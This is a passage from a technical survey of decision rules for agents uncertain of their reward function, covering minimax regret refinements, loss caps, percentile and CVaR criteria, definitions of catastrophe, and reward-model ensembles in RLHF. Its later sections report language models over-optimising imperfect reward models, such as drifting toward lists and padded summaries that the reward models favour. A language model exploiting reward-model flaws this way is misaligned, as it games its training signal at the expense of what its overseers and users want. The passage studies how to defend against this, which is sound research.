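Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, give the example of a T-shaped maze where the agent has to turn left or right without seeing the goal. It gets 1 for the correct turn and −1 for the wrong one. Flipping a coin gives an expected return of 0 and a regret of 1, and no policy has a smaller worst-case regret. In ordinary mazes the reward is 0.9 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, so regret never exceeds 0.9. An agent that flips a coin in the T-mazes and never solves an ordinary maze therefore achieves minimax regret.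 An adversary that maximises regret will keep presenting T-mazes, although the agent has nothing left to learn from them.

Beukman and colleagues refine minimax regret in rounds:

1. Find a minimax-regret policy and the mix of environments that the adversary chooses against it.
2. Fix the policy's behaviour after every history of observations and actions that it could encounter in those environments.
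3. Set those environments aside and minimise the worst regret over the remaining ones, changing only the behaviour that step 2 left free.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no environments remain.

In the example, the agent learns to pick a direction with equal probability in the T-mazes and then learns to solve the ordinary mazes, which look different. Beukman and colleagues prove that the policy still achieves minimax regret after every round. Its regret in the environments already set aside doesn't change, and its highest regret over the remaining ones never rises.

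Reapplying minimax regret after every observation can destroy the original guarantee. Suppose the agent sees a signal that identifies the true environment, A or B, 99% of the time, and must then bet $100 on which it is in. Following the signal earns $98 on average, so its regret is $2. If the agent instead recalculates after seeing the signal, both environments are still possible and it has no probabilities for them, so it flips a coin and its regret rises to $100.

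The refinement did much better than standard regret-based training in the experiments. In one, the agent had to pull the correct one of 64 levers. The adversary could hide the answer, and the rewards were ten times as large when it did. The smallest possible worst-case regret is about 19.7 when the answer is hidden, while even a wrong choice has a regret of only 2 when it is visible. The agent trained the standard way picked roughly at random even when it could see the answer, and the agent trained with the refinement picked correctly every time. On a simulated four-legged robot that could also face an unwinnable guessing task, the average walking score over ten runs was −50 with standard training and 257 with the refinement.

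The researchers designed these tests to have high unavoidable regret, and they note that this problem hasn't mattered much in earlier benchmarks. Their guarantees assume that each round reaches equilibrium, which may not happen in training. Their algorithm also requires knowing which histories are possible in the environments already set aside.

### Breaking ties with the next-worst case

The refinement doesn't help an agent that is unsure only of its reward function and can't observe its rewards. Such an agent sees the same things under every candidate, so step 2 determines everything it does. A more general remedy is to compare policies by their worst regret, then break ties by their second-worst regret, and so on. Beukman and colleagues leave this for future work.

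Suppose the agent in the running example must first go left or right and then choose N, A or H. Suppose also that two candidates replace R3: R4, which gives a reward of 40 for going left, and R5, which gives 40 for going right. Neither depends on the later choice, and R1 and R2 don't depend on the turn. Flipping a coin for the turn gives a regret of 20 under both R4 and R5, and no policy has a lower regret under both. Every later choice is then minimax-regret optimal.

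| Choice after the coin flip | Regrets, largest first |
|---|---|
| N | 20, 20, 10, 0 |
| A | 20, 20, 1, 0 |
| H | 20, 20, 7, 2 |
| A with probability 10/11, otherwise N | 20, 20, 0.91, 0.91 |

Breaking the ties restores the original choice of A with probability 10/11. If there are only a few candidate reward functions, the agent can find this policy by solving a series of linear programs. Each program minimises the largest remaining regret, and the agent then fixes the regrets that no policy can reduce further without raising another.

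The same method works for the other two criteria when R3 is in the set. An agent that maximises improvement over H goes back to acting with probability 5/11. A maximin agent compares second-worst returns of 0 for N, −1 for A and −2 for H, so it does nothing. Tie-breaking gives the maximin agent a definite choice but doesn't make it less cautious.

If the agent must pick a single policy, breaking ties by the next-worst return can also make its choice depend on how many times the designers list each candidate. Suppose policy X returns 0 and 2 under two candidates, and Y returns 3 and 0. Both have a worst return of 0, so the agent picks Y for its higher next-worst return. If the second candidate is listed twice, the returns become 0, 2, 2 for X and 3, 0, 0 for Y, and the agent picks X. An agent that can randomise avoids this by choosing Y with probability 0.4 and X otherwise, which gives an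 expected return of 1.2 under both candidates, however often each is listed.

Tie-breaking also works only when the worst-case returns are exactly equal. If H returns −49.9 under R3 and the others return −50, a maximin agent still chooses H without comparing second-worst returns. The designers could let the agent treat worst cases within some tolerance as equal, but they would have to choose the tolerance, and that choice can change the policy. In this example, the agent does nothing if the tolerance is 0.1 and continues present practice if there is none.

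## Weighing missed gains against losses

Minimax regret looks sensible in the running example partly because acting risks a loss of only 1. Suppose the agent can instead choose a policy A′ that returns 100 under R1 and −90 under R2, while doing nothing returns 0 under both. A maximin agent does nothing, because A′ could return −90. Doing nothing has a regret of 100 under R1, and A′ has a regret of 90 under R2, so a minimax-regret agent that must pick a single policy picks A′ and risks a return of −90. If it can randomise, it chooses A′ with probability 10/19, or about 53%, and its expected return under R2 is about −47.

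Many people would hesitate to run an agent that takes this gamble when nobody knows how likely R2 is. The case for minimax regret as a safe rule that is also less conservative than maximin needs four premises:

1. The right reward function is in the candidate set.
2. Gains and losses under different candidates are on the same scale.
3. Missing a gain is as bad as suffering a loss of the same size.
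4. If the agent chooses badly, people can reverse the choice.

### The candidate set and the scale

All three criteria depend on the set containing the true reward function, or one close to it. If the true function differs from some candidate by at most $\epsilon$ in every state-action pair, each policy's return under the two differs by at most $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, and its regret by at most twice that. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the agent's regret can exceed the computed bound by at most 2.

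The loss can be much larger if the right reward function was overlooked and resembles none of the candidates. Suppose that under it A′ returns −1,000 and doing nothing returns 0. The maximin agent does nothing and loses nothing, while the minimax-regret agent chooses A′ and loses 1,000, although its computed worst regret was 90. The designers could equally have overlooked a reward function under which A′ returns 1,000, but overlooked effects are probably harmful more often than helpful. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, give part of the reason. People have spent a long time arranging the world to suit themselves, so its present state is evidence of what they want. A change nobody thought about is more likely to spoil that arrangement than to improve it.

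The premise about scale has to hold quite precisely here. If the designers have understated R2's unit by 12%, the loss is 100.8, and an agent that must pick a single policy should do nothing. An agent that can randomise is less sensitive to this error, because correcting it only lowers the probability of A′ from 0.53 to 0.50.

### Is a missed gain as bad as a loss?

Regret against the best policy has two parts. If $V^*_R$ is the best return under $R$ and $B$ is a baseline such as doing nothing, then

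$$\mathrm{Reg}_R(\pi) = \underbrace{V^*_R - \max\{V_R(\pi), V_R(B)\}}_{\text{missed gain}} + \underbrace{\max\{0,\; V_R(B) - V_R(\pi)\}}_{\text{loss}}.$$

N's regret of 100 is all missed gain, and the regret of 90 for A′ is all loss. Minimax regret gives missed gains and losses equal weight, but most people think destroying something others already have is worse than failing to provide something new. The people who would bear the loss may also not be the ones who would have gained.

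The usual reply is that the reward function should already reflect how bad losses are. If losing 90 is much worse than gaining 90 is good, A′ should return something like −900 under R2, and then a minimax-regret agent that must pick a single policy does nothing. This is right in principle. An agent that averages with equal weights also picks A′ at the original numbers, since its mean return is 5, so anyone who objects to the choice must object either to the numbers or to being indifferent to risk. In practice, though, the numbers are unreliable. Designers use a candidate set because they can't specify rewards exactly, so it would be odd to assume that they had weighted losses correctly.

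They could instead count each unit of loss $\kappa$ times. The agent that can randomise then chooses A′ with probability $100/(100 + 90\kappa)$, which is 0.36 for $\kappa = 2$ and 0.1 for $\kappa = 10$. For a short list of candidates, the problem is still a linear program when $\kappa$ is at least 1. The drawback is that someone also has to justify the value of $\kappa$.

The objection is much weaker when the status quo is harmful. If we subtract 100 from both returns under R1 and leave R2 alone, N returns −100 and A′ returns 0 under R1. The regrets stay the same, but what looked like a missed gain is now a loss that people suffer if the agent stays idle. Even a maximin agent now picks A′, because its worst return is −90 and N's is −100.

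Medicine has many such cases, since an untreated patient may die. Rigter (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, describes an aggressive treatment that is best for most patients but harms a minority, and suggests that it may be best to let each patient decide which risk to take. An agent that weighted losses from the status quo ten times as heavily as gains would give A′ a probability of only 0.1 in both versions of the example, including the one where doing nothing returns −100. Extra weight on losses therefore makes sense only when the status quo is acceptable.

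### Can people reverse the choice?

In a single-state MDP with a discount factor of 0.9, A′ earns 10 per step under R1 and loses 9 per step under R2. An agent that always takes A′ therefore gains 100 in total under R1 or loses 90 under R2. If people notice the harm after one step and stop the agent, it loses only 9, which makes trying A′ a good gamble.

If the first step commits the agent for good, the agent loses the full 90 however quickly people find out. Doing nothing usually leaves the choice open. Suppose the agent waits for $d$ steps, learns which candidate is right, and then acts if R1 is. Its regret under R1 is $100(1 - 0.9^d)$, which is 10 for one step and about 65 for ten. This stays below 90 if the agent learns the answer within 21 steps, so in that case even minimax regret favors waiting over an irreversible A′.

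Choosing A′ looks wrong partly because the table leaves out the option of waiting, as if doing nothing now meant doing nothing forever. But waiting helps only if the agent will learn more about its reward function. The agent doesn't observe its rewards in this model, so someone has to inform it, either by answering questions or by taking over the decision, as the mentor does in Cohen and Hutter's design. Waiting can also mean losing an opportunity, as when a patient gets worse while the doctors deliberate.

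### Suboptimal or harmful

An agent can have a regret of 100 because it left everything as it was, as N does under R1, or a regret of 90 because it left people 90 worse off, as A′ does under R2. Marklund and colleagues object to much of the theory of misaligned AI because it measures performance against the best achievable, which doesn't distinguish an agent that helps less than it could from one that does harm.

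They also reject the worst achievable return as a benchmark. A capable and malicious agent would produce that return, whereas the usual worry is that an agent whose goal differs from what people want will cause a disaster as a side effect. They compare this to people clearing a rainforest without meaning to hurt the animals in it.

Marklund and colleagues use an MDP in which the reward function, the transitions and the starting state are all random. The randomness represents the designer's uncertainty, including specification uncertainty, their term for the uncertainty that remains when she could in principle write down her preferences but hasn't had the time. A separate set of transition probabilities describes a world without the agent, where people carry on with their lives and may go on improving things. The baseline value $V^\emptyset$ is the expected return in that world, and performance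 below it counts as harmful.

A robot that knocks over a vase also falls below the baseline, so a definition of catastrophe needs a second reference value. Marklund and colleagues use the orthogonal value $V^\perp$. This is the expected return of a random sequence of states that is independent of the reward function and whose distribution has the shortest possible description as a computer program. One very simple distribution makes every state equally likely at every step. Such a sequence has none of the features that make the present world good for people. Performance $V$ is $\eta$-catastrophic, for $\eta$ between 0 and 1, if

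$$V \le \eta V^\perp + (1-\eta) V^\emptyset.$$

With $\eta = 0.5$, the agent has undone at least half of the difference between the world without it and a world unrelated to human preferences.

They calculate the orthogonal value and the baseline value for a 48 × 48 grid with one randomly placed cell that people want to be near and another that they want to avoid. Past human activity has probably left the starting state near the good cell, and without an agent the state drifts closer to it. Any sequence of states chosen without regard to the reward function has an expected return of 0, so the orthogonal value is 0. The baseline value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the favourable starting state and 3.7 from later improvement. An agent with a return of 3.9, half the baseline value, would still be 0.5-catastrophic even though its return is positive.

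Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that nobody would call a path across a grid a catastrophe, so they also discuss the computer game Minecraft. A designer wants an agent to help build a particular city in a world of a billion cells, each of which can hold one of 440 types of block. She would hate some other cities, such as one where every building looks like a giant spider. A world of random blocks contains almost nothing she wants, but almost certainly no spider buildings either, so its value is far below the baseline and far above the worst case. The program for this random distribution needs only 12 symbols, and Marklund and colleagues argue informally that no program that short could describe a desirable city.

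The definition depends on the programming language, because someone could construct a language in which the ideal city has the shortest description. Marklund and colleagues regard such languages as pathological, but they leave open why simple states in ordinary languages are unlikely to be desirable. In an appendix, they prove an upper bound on the probability that a simple distribution can give to outcomes that few programs produce. The bound contains an unspecified constant, so it shows a tendency but gives no figure for Minecraft. The definition also requires the baseline value to exceed the orthogonal value, which Marklund and colleagues expect in realistic cases but can't guarantee.

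A further limit, which matters more for an agent that is unsure of its reward function, is that the definition averages performance over the designer's uncertainty. If R1 and R2 are equally likely, A′ has an expected return of 5. This is above the baseline of 0, so A′ isn't catastrophic to any degree, even though it loses 90 under R2. A designer could instead apply the definition to each candidate reward function separately. If the orthogonal value under R2 were −100, A′ would be 0.9-catastrophic under R2. Marklund and colleagues don't do this. They define the term for use in later analysis and don't propose a rule for choosing policies.

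### A cap on the loss

Designers can keep minimax regret and limit how far the agent may fall below the baseline. The agent then minimises its worst regret subject to

$$V_R(\pi) \ge V_R(\pi_B) - L \quad \text{for every candidate } R,$$

where $L$ is the cap. Some policy always satisfies this, because the baseline does. For a short list of candidates, the cap only adds one linear constraint per candidate to the linear program. With N as the baseline:

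| Cap on expected loss | Probability of A′ | Expected returns under R1, R2 | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 100 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 10, −9 | 90 |
| 45 | 0.5 | 50, −45 | 50 |
| None | 0.53 | 52.6, −47.4 | 47.4 |

The agent with a cap of 9 has the same worst regret, 90, as an agent that always chooses A′, because regret counts a missed gain the same as a loss. The capped agent misses an expected gain of 90 under R1, while the other agent loses 90 under R2.

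In this example, a cap of 9 has the same effect as counting losses ten times, but the two methods differ when the stakes are small. For the original policy A, which loses only 1, a cap of 9 changes nothing, while counting losses ten times would lower the probability of acting from 10/11 to 1/2.

The cap applies to the expected loss. An agent that draws once has a one-in-ten chance of drawing A′, in which case it loses the full 90 under R2. If harm builds up step by step, the agent can avoid that risk by following A′ for one step and then stopping, which loses exactly 9 under R2 and gains exactly 10 under R1. If the harm comes all at once, the agent can keep its actual loss below 9 only by never choosing A′.

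A cap also brings back some of the conservatism that minimax regret was meant to remove. A single far-fetched candidate under which A′ loses 9,000 would reduce the probability of choosing A′ to 0.001. The cap protects people only from losses relative to the baseline. When doing nothing returns −100 under R1, an agent with a cap of 9 still leaves them with an expected return of −90, so this method too needs a tolerable baseline.

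### Leaving out the least likely cases

If the designers have a probability distribution over the candidates, they can tell the agent to ignore the most unfavourable few per cent. Delage and Mannor (2010), in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, present such percentile criteria as a trade-off between optimistic and pessimistic views. The agent looks for the policy with the highest return $y$ that it can promise with probability at least $\tau$:

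$$\max_{\pi,\, y}\; y \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Pr\big(V_R(\pi) \ge y\big) \ge \tau.$$

The probability $\tau$ controls how conservative the agent is. *Risk Aversion to Parameter Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2019) points out that the criterion becomes an ordinary worst-case rule at $\tau = 1$.

This problem is NP-hard in general. Chen and Bowling (2012), in *Tractable Objectives for Robust Policy Optimization*, report that Delage and Mannor proved it hard even for short tasks, but solved it efficiently when the rewards follow a normal distribution. Linearity explains why the normal case is easy. If the rewards have mean $m$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, a policy with visitation frequencies $f$ has a normally distributed return, and the promised level is

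$$f \cdot m - z_\tau \sqrt{f^\top \Sigma f},$$

with $z_\tau \approx 1.64$ for $\tau = 0.95$. So the agent maximises its mean return minus a multiple of the standard deviation. An agent with this objective makes the same choice after a change of unit that all candidates share, unlike one that penalises the variance.

A percentile's weakness is that it doesn't account for the size of the losses it excludes. If R2 has a probability of 4% and $\tau$ is 0.95, the agent picks A′, and would still pick it if the loss were nine million.

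### Averaging over the worst cases

Conditional value at risk, a measure from finance, is the average over the worst share of cases, such as the worst 5%. If R2 has a probability of 4%, the worst 5% for A′ consists of four percentage points at −90 and one at 100, which average −52, so the agent does nothing.

Chen and Bowling propose a related family of objectives between the average and the worst case. $N$ candidate reward functions are drawn at random, an opponent picks the $k$ that are worst for the policy, and the policy's score is its average return over those $k$. If $N = 1$, this is the ordinary average. If $k = 1$ and $N$ is large, it is nearly the worst case, and if $k$ and $N$ grow in proportion, it approaches conditional value at risk. Chen and Bowling compute approximately optimal policies using an algorithm for large zero-sum games that needs only samples from the distribution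 over reward functions.

The next table gives the probability of R2 below which the agent prefers A′ to doing nothing.

| Criterion | If A′ loses 90 under R2 | If A′ loses 900 under R2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average return | 52.6% | 10% |
| Worst of ten sampled candidates | 7.2% | 1.0% |
| Return promised with 95% probability | 5% | 5% |
| Average over the worst 5% | 2.6% | 0.5% |

An agent that averages over the worst 5% acts if R2 has a probability of 2% but does nothing if it has a probability of 3%, and estimates of small probabilities are usually the least reliable.

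Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, combine the average over the worst cases with the ordinary average. For a performance measure $\psi$, their agent maximises

$$\lambda\, \mathbb{E}[\psi(\pi,R)] + (1-\lambda)\, \mathrm{CVaR}[\psi(\pi,R)],$$

where CVaR stands for conditional value at risk and $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. With R2 at 4%, A′ has a mean of 92.4 and a worst-5% average of −52, so the agent acts if $\lambda$ is above 0.36. The measure $\psi$ can be the return or the gain over a demonstrator, which Brown and colleagues call baseline regret. Subtracting the demonstrator's return affects the choice only through the CVaR term. Both versions are linear programs. One for a grid of 3,600 states took about two minutes on a laptop.

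In Brown and colleagues' first experiment, doing nothing is the risky choice. A factory has machines that age through four states, and in each state the agent either replaces parts or does nothing. Replacement has a normally distributed cost. Doing nothing is cheap on average but has a small chance of being very expensive, and this risk grows as the machine ages. They drew 2,000 reward functions from these distributions and averaged over the worst 1%. With $\lambda = 1$, the agent never replaced anything. With $\lambda = 0$, it sometimes replaced parts in the second and third states and always did so in the fourth. Intermediate values greatly improved the worst cases while lowering average return only a little. A maximin agent would have no basis for choosing, because neither cost distribution has an upper limit and every policy's worst case is therefore infinitely bad.

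In the second experiment, the agent saw one demonstration on a grid of red and white cells with unknown penalties. The demonstrator stayed on white cells and went to the exit, but the demonstration didn't cover the top right corner, where the shortest route to the exit crosses red cells. Brown and colleagues drew 2,000 reward functions from the distribution that the demonstration implied and averaged over the worst 5%. An agent that used only the mean reward took the shortcut. With $\lambda = 0$, the agent that compared itself with the demonstrator avoided red cells completely, because the demonstrator had never entered one. The agent that considered its own return took a shortcut through one red cell, because white cells might also carry a high penalty and a longer route crosses more of them.

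Brown and colleagues report that both versions did much better than two earlier methods. One was a linear-programming form of Syed and Schapire's criterion, which produced a highly random policy that sometimes took a long time to reach the exit. The comparison is unfair to this criterion because Brown and colleagues changed it to allow positive and negative weights on every feature. As Syed and Schapire had observed, allowing both signs forces the guaranteed gain to zero and makes the agent imitate the demonstrator. Brown and colleagues also evaluated all the policies on the same distribution of reward functions that their own method had optimised for.

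*Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) explains that an agent optimizing improvement over a baseline stays close to the demonstrator only where the evidence is weak. If the evidence clearly shows that some states are bad, the agent visits them less often than a flawed demonstrator did.

Both versions depend on the probability distribution and on the scale of the candidates. Brown and colleagues scale every sampled reward function so that its vector of feature weights has length 1. This convention, rather than evidence, determines how losses under one candidate compare with gains under another. They warn that their method doesn't guarantee safety, because it protects only against uncertainty the agent has represented. Like maximin value, it protects expected returns, not single runs.

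## Worst-case criteria with ensembles of learned reward models

Developers of language models usually fit a reward function to human judgements instead of writing one by hand. Several fitted functions can match the judgements equally well and still disagree about a new answer, so the developers have something close to a set of candidate reward functions.

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) describes in three steps. Developers first train a language model on good example answers. The model then writes pairs of answers to many prompts, people pick the better answer in each pair, and the developers fit a second network, the reward model, to those choices. Finally, they train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. In the terms used so far, the prompt is the state, a whole answer is a single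 action, and the language model is the policy. A simpler method, best-of-$n$ sampling, replaces the last step by having the model write $n$ answers and giving the user the one the reward model scores highest.

Both methods can exploit mistakes in the reward model. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton found in 2023 that optimising against an imperfect reward model can eventually lower the score from a better model, while the imperfect model's score may keep rising. Researchers call this over-optimisation.

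The common remedy is an ensemble of reward models trained for the same task, often differing only in random seed. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models for each task and size. The largest summary-judging models all predicted about 71% of held-out human choices correctly. But when two of them each picked the best of 16 summaries, they picked the same one 57% of the time if their networks came from the same pretraining run (the initial training on general text), and only 40% of the time if they came from different runs.

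### Scores without a zero point

Reward models are usually fitted with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that answer $y_2$ beats answer $y_1$ for prompt $x$ is

$$\sigma\big(r(x,y_2) - r(x,y_1)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Only the difference between the scores matters. Adding a constant $C(x)$ to every score for a prompt $x$ does not change how well the reward model fits the comparisons, and the constant can vary from prompt to prompt. The comparisons do fix the unit, since a difference of 1 always means that the better answer wins about 73% of the time.

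Taking the lowest raw score across an ensemble is therefore maximin value with arbitrary zero points. Suppose two reward models score the answers N, A and H as R1 and R2 do in the running example. The lowest-score rule picks N, but it would pick A if the second model's scores were all 5 higher, which the comparisons allow. The rule could favor a cautious answer on one prompt and a bold one on the next for no reason in the data. Eisenstein and colleagues call the minimum "meaningless" when the models choose different constants. Averaging the scores avoids the problem.

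Subtracting each model's score for a reference answer $y_0$ removes the constants:

$$\max_y\ \min_i\ \big[\, r_i(x,y) - r_i(x,y_0) \,\big].$$

This is guaranteed improvement over a baseline that always answers $y_0$. If H is the reference answer, the rule picks A for any values of the constants.

*Generative Reward Models* (2024) notes that earlier projects subtracted a reference score, either that of a human-written answer or that of a sample from the starting model. *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) subtracts the scores of baseline answers during training and reports better results as judged by both people and GPT models. With a single reward model, subtracting a number that depends only on the prompt cannot change which answers are best, so any benefit has to come from steadier training. But when the rule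 takes a minimum over several models, the subtraction can change which answers are best.

Eisenstein and colleagues instead set the zero point of each reward model's scores during training. For each compared pair of answers, they add a small penalty on the square of the sum of the two scores, which pulls the pair's average score towards zero. The lowest score in the ensemble then roughly measures the improvement over a typical answer in the comparison data.

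The ensemble rule also differs from maximin value as defined so far because it takes the minimum separately for each answer, not for the policy as a whole. Under this rule, a policy gains nothing by hedging between an answer that scores 10 and −1 under the two models and one that scores −1 and 10. Both answers have a minimum of −1, so the rule ranks them below an answer that scores 0 under each model. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' step-by-step planner was more cautious than their whole-path planner for the same reason.

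### The first experiments

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared four ways to score a language model's answers: a single reward model, the average of five reward models, the lowest of the five scores (worst-case optimisation), and the average minus a multiple of the variance (uncertainty-weighted optimisation). A reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for human judgement and labelled the answers to 46,000 prompts. In some runs, the researchers flipped 25% of the labels to imitate human disagreement. The ensemble members, most with 44 million parameters, were trained on the same data with different random seeds. The language model had 1.4 billion parameters.

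In best-of-$n$ sampling with up to 12,500 answers per prompt and clean labels, all three ensemble rules raised the final score from the 7-billion-parameter judge by about 30% over a single reward model. With noisy labels the gain was up to about 75%, but the average over-optimised while the two cautious rules did not. The gap between the average and the lowest score looks smaller in win rates. Answers chosen by the lowest score beat those chosen by a single model on 58.3% of prompts, compared with 57.8% for answers chosen by the average.

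The rules differed more clearly under reinforcement learning. With the smallest reward models (7 million parameters), the lowest-score policy beat the single-model policies 57.9% of the time, while the average-score policy beat them only 50.8% of the time, though the standard deviations were 3 to 4 points. The cautious rules reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it on their own.

Coste and colleagues do not describe any step that fixes the per-prompt constants. The lowest-score rule still worked, perhaps because models that share a pretrained network and training data end up with similar zero points.

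Eisenstein and colleagues fitted reward models to human comparisons and varied the pretraining as well as the later fitting. The next table gives the share of prompts on which best-of-$n$ sampling beat the starting model. The five reward models came from separate pretraining runs, and a larger reward model was the judge.

| Task and size of reward model | Single model | Average of five | Lowest of five |
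|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220 million parameters | 68.5% | 72.1% | 72.7% |
| Summaries, 3 billion | 85.3% | 90.0% | 88.3% |
| Helpful dialogue, 220 million | 72.7% | 75.2% | 74.1% |
| Helpful dialogue, 3 billion | 77.9% | 81.6% | 79.2% |

The lowest score beats a single model in every row, but it usually does 1 to 2.5 points worse than the average. It beats the average only with the smallest models on summaries. The judge was trained on the same comparisons as the ensemble, so it may share some of the ensemble's mistakes.

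Those shared mistakes are the main limit of the approach. After reinforcement learning for helpfulness, about half of the language model's answers were lists, compared with about 8% of the answers in the comparison data. Summaries roughly doubled in length and copied longer passages from the source. When the aim was factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. All five reward models tended to favour these changes, so the lowest score was high too. Switching to minimax regret or guaranteed improvement would not help, because the set does not contain the right reward function and every candidate in it prefers the same bad answer.

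### The penalty for drifting from the starting model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback nearly always includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model $\pi_0$. The language model maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0),$$

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average logarithm of how much likelier the new policy makes its answers than the starting model did. The best policy is proportional to $\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. *Direct Preference Optimization* gives two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the model near the answers on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety.

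The penalty also ties the model to a baseline, but less strictly. An agent that maximises guaranteed improvement leaves its baseline only for a gain under every candidate reward function, whereas a penalised model leaves it whenever the gain in score exceeds the penalty for moving. That penalty is the same whether or not the reward models agree. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that developers want the model to move away from the baseline where they are confident of an improvement.

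A heavy penalty makes the criteria hard to tell apart. Suppose the starting model answers N or A with equal probability, and H is only a reference answer. Each rule in the table combines the two reward models' scores for each answer, and the policy then maximises the combined score minus the penalty.

| Rule | A's advantage over N | Chance of A if β = 1 | If β = 10 | If β = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
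| Lowest raw score | −1 | 27% | 48% | 50% |
| Smallest gain over H | 4 | 98% | 60% | 51% |
| Average score | 4.5 | 99% | 61% | 51% |
| Largest regret, counted as negative | 9 | 99.99% | 71% | 52% |

At β = 100 a tester could hardly tell the rules apart. Eisenstein and colleagues' results for helpful dialogue with the 3-billion-parameter reward models follow the same pattern. The numbers are average scores from the larger judge.

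| Penalty | Single model | Average of five | Average minus standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.25 | 2.65 | 2.69 |
| 0.1 | 1.59 | 1.72 | 1.70 |
| 0.3 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.73 |

They report no reinforcement-learning results for the lowest score.

In Coste and colleagues' experiments, a penalty of 0.01 with either cautious rule prevented over-optimisation with no notable loss of quality, while a single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2 and lost a good deal of quality. For the main comparison, they gave each rule the penalty that produced its best final result, which with noisy labels was 0.1 for the average and 0.01 for the others. This is a reasonable way to show each rule at its best, but differences between the curves then reflect both the rule and the penalty. They also chose the penalties using the judge that stood in for people, and a real developer can't consult such a judge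 so freely.

The two kinds of caution also overlap in theory. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) shows that maximising the worst case over a set of plausible reward models amounts to adding a drift penalty, but with the starting model and the new one swapped inside the divergence. A developer who adds only a drift penalty may therefore be applying maximin value to a set of reward models they never specified.

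Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the ensemble rules from one formula. An imagined opponent shifts weight towards the reward models with the lowest scores and pays $\beta$ for each unit of divergence from the original weights. The resulting score for an answer is

$$-\beta \log \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} e^{-r_i(x,y)/\beta}.$$

As $\beta$ shrinks, this approaches the lowest score, and as $\beta$ grows, it approaches the average. If the scores are normally distributed, it equals the average minus $1/(2\beta)$ times the variance, which is the uncertainty-weighted rule. Hahami and colleagues use the same $\beta$ for the opponent and the drift penalty, and conclude that averaging is essentially optimal when the penalty is heavy. They grant that the two values of $\beta$ need not be equal. They report no experiments, and warn that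 with five reward models the estimated variance is typically off by about 71%.

### Later work

Researchers disagree about whether the drift penalty is too weak or too strong. Both sides can be right, because the penalty measures distance from the starting model and not how well the comparison data cover an answer. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) proves that a policy can stay close to the starting model and still exploit answers that the data barely cover. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) finds good policies far from the starting model, which the penalty would have excluded. In its experiments, dropping the penalty caused no reward hacking when the reward model was fine-tuned to be pessimistic.

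*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a baseline-relative rule. Direct preference optimisation trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model, but the trained model still implies a score for each answer, $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_0)$. Barla and colleagues split the comparisons into $L$ parts and train one policy on each. They subtract from each policy's implied score the average score that policy gives to the answers to the same prompt in the other parts, then take the lowest of the $L$ results. They prove that, with finitely many prompts and answers and a large enough $L$, the estimated gain over the data's average answer probably doesn't exceed the true gain.

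A prompt that isn't in the training data has no such answers, so the correction drops out of the formula. What remains is the implied score, which for an exactly trained policy equals

$$r_i(x,y) - \beta \log \sum_{y'} \pi_0(y' \mid x)\, e^{r_i(x,y')/\beta}.$$

The subtracted term is close to the best available score when $\beta$ is small and to the starting model's average score when $\beta$ is large. On new prompts, the rule therefore lies between minimising regret and maximising improvement over the starting model, although Barla and colleagues present it simply as pessimism.

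They measured how often each method's answers beat the starting model's on a standard set of instructions. With their method, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model won 76.1% of the time, compared with 70.7% and 69.7% for two earlier pessimistic methods. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model won 87.2%, compared with 82.8% and 72.4% for the same two methods. Each figure comes from the method's best training epoch. Ordinary direct preference optimisation improved for a few epochs and then got sharply worse, while their method levelled out. The earlier methods assume that developers know how the answers in the data were produced, whereas these answers came from a mixed pool of models, including GPT-4. Two or three ensemble members were enough, and on two of the models, adding more made the results worse because each member then trained on less data.

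Other work uses forms of caution that don't need an ensemble. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) penalises unfamiliar answers in best-of-$n$ sampling and proves that this improves on ordinary best-of-$n$ in a deliberately simplified setting. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) also adds pessimism at the sampling stage and proves that its method achieves optimal regret, but regret there means the shortfall under the one true reward function, not the largest shortfall over a set of candidates.

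No published study seems to directly compare maximin value, minimax regret and guaranteed improvement on learned reward models. Coste et al. and Eisenstein et al. tested averages, medians, minimums and variance penalties, but neither tested a regret rule or compared the minimum with and without a reference answer.

Such a test would take little extra computation in best-of-$n$ sampling, since each reward model has already scored every answer. For each model, a regret rule would calculate how far each answer falls below the highest score among the $n$ answers. It would then pick the answer whose largest shortfall is smallest. Its likely weakness is that a flawed reward model may give its highest score to nonsense. That one answer would raise the regret of all the sensible ones under that model, as D did in the running example, and pull the choice towards answers the flawed model scores highly.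 Such a nonsense answer is more likely to appear when the language model samples more answers.
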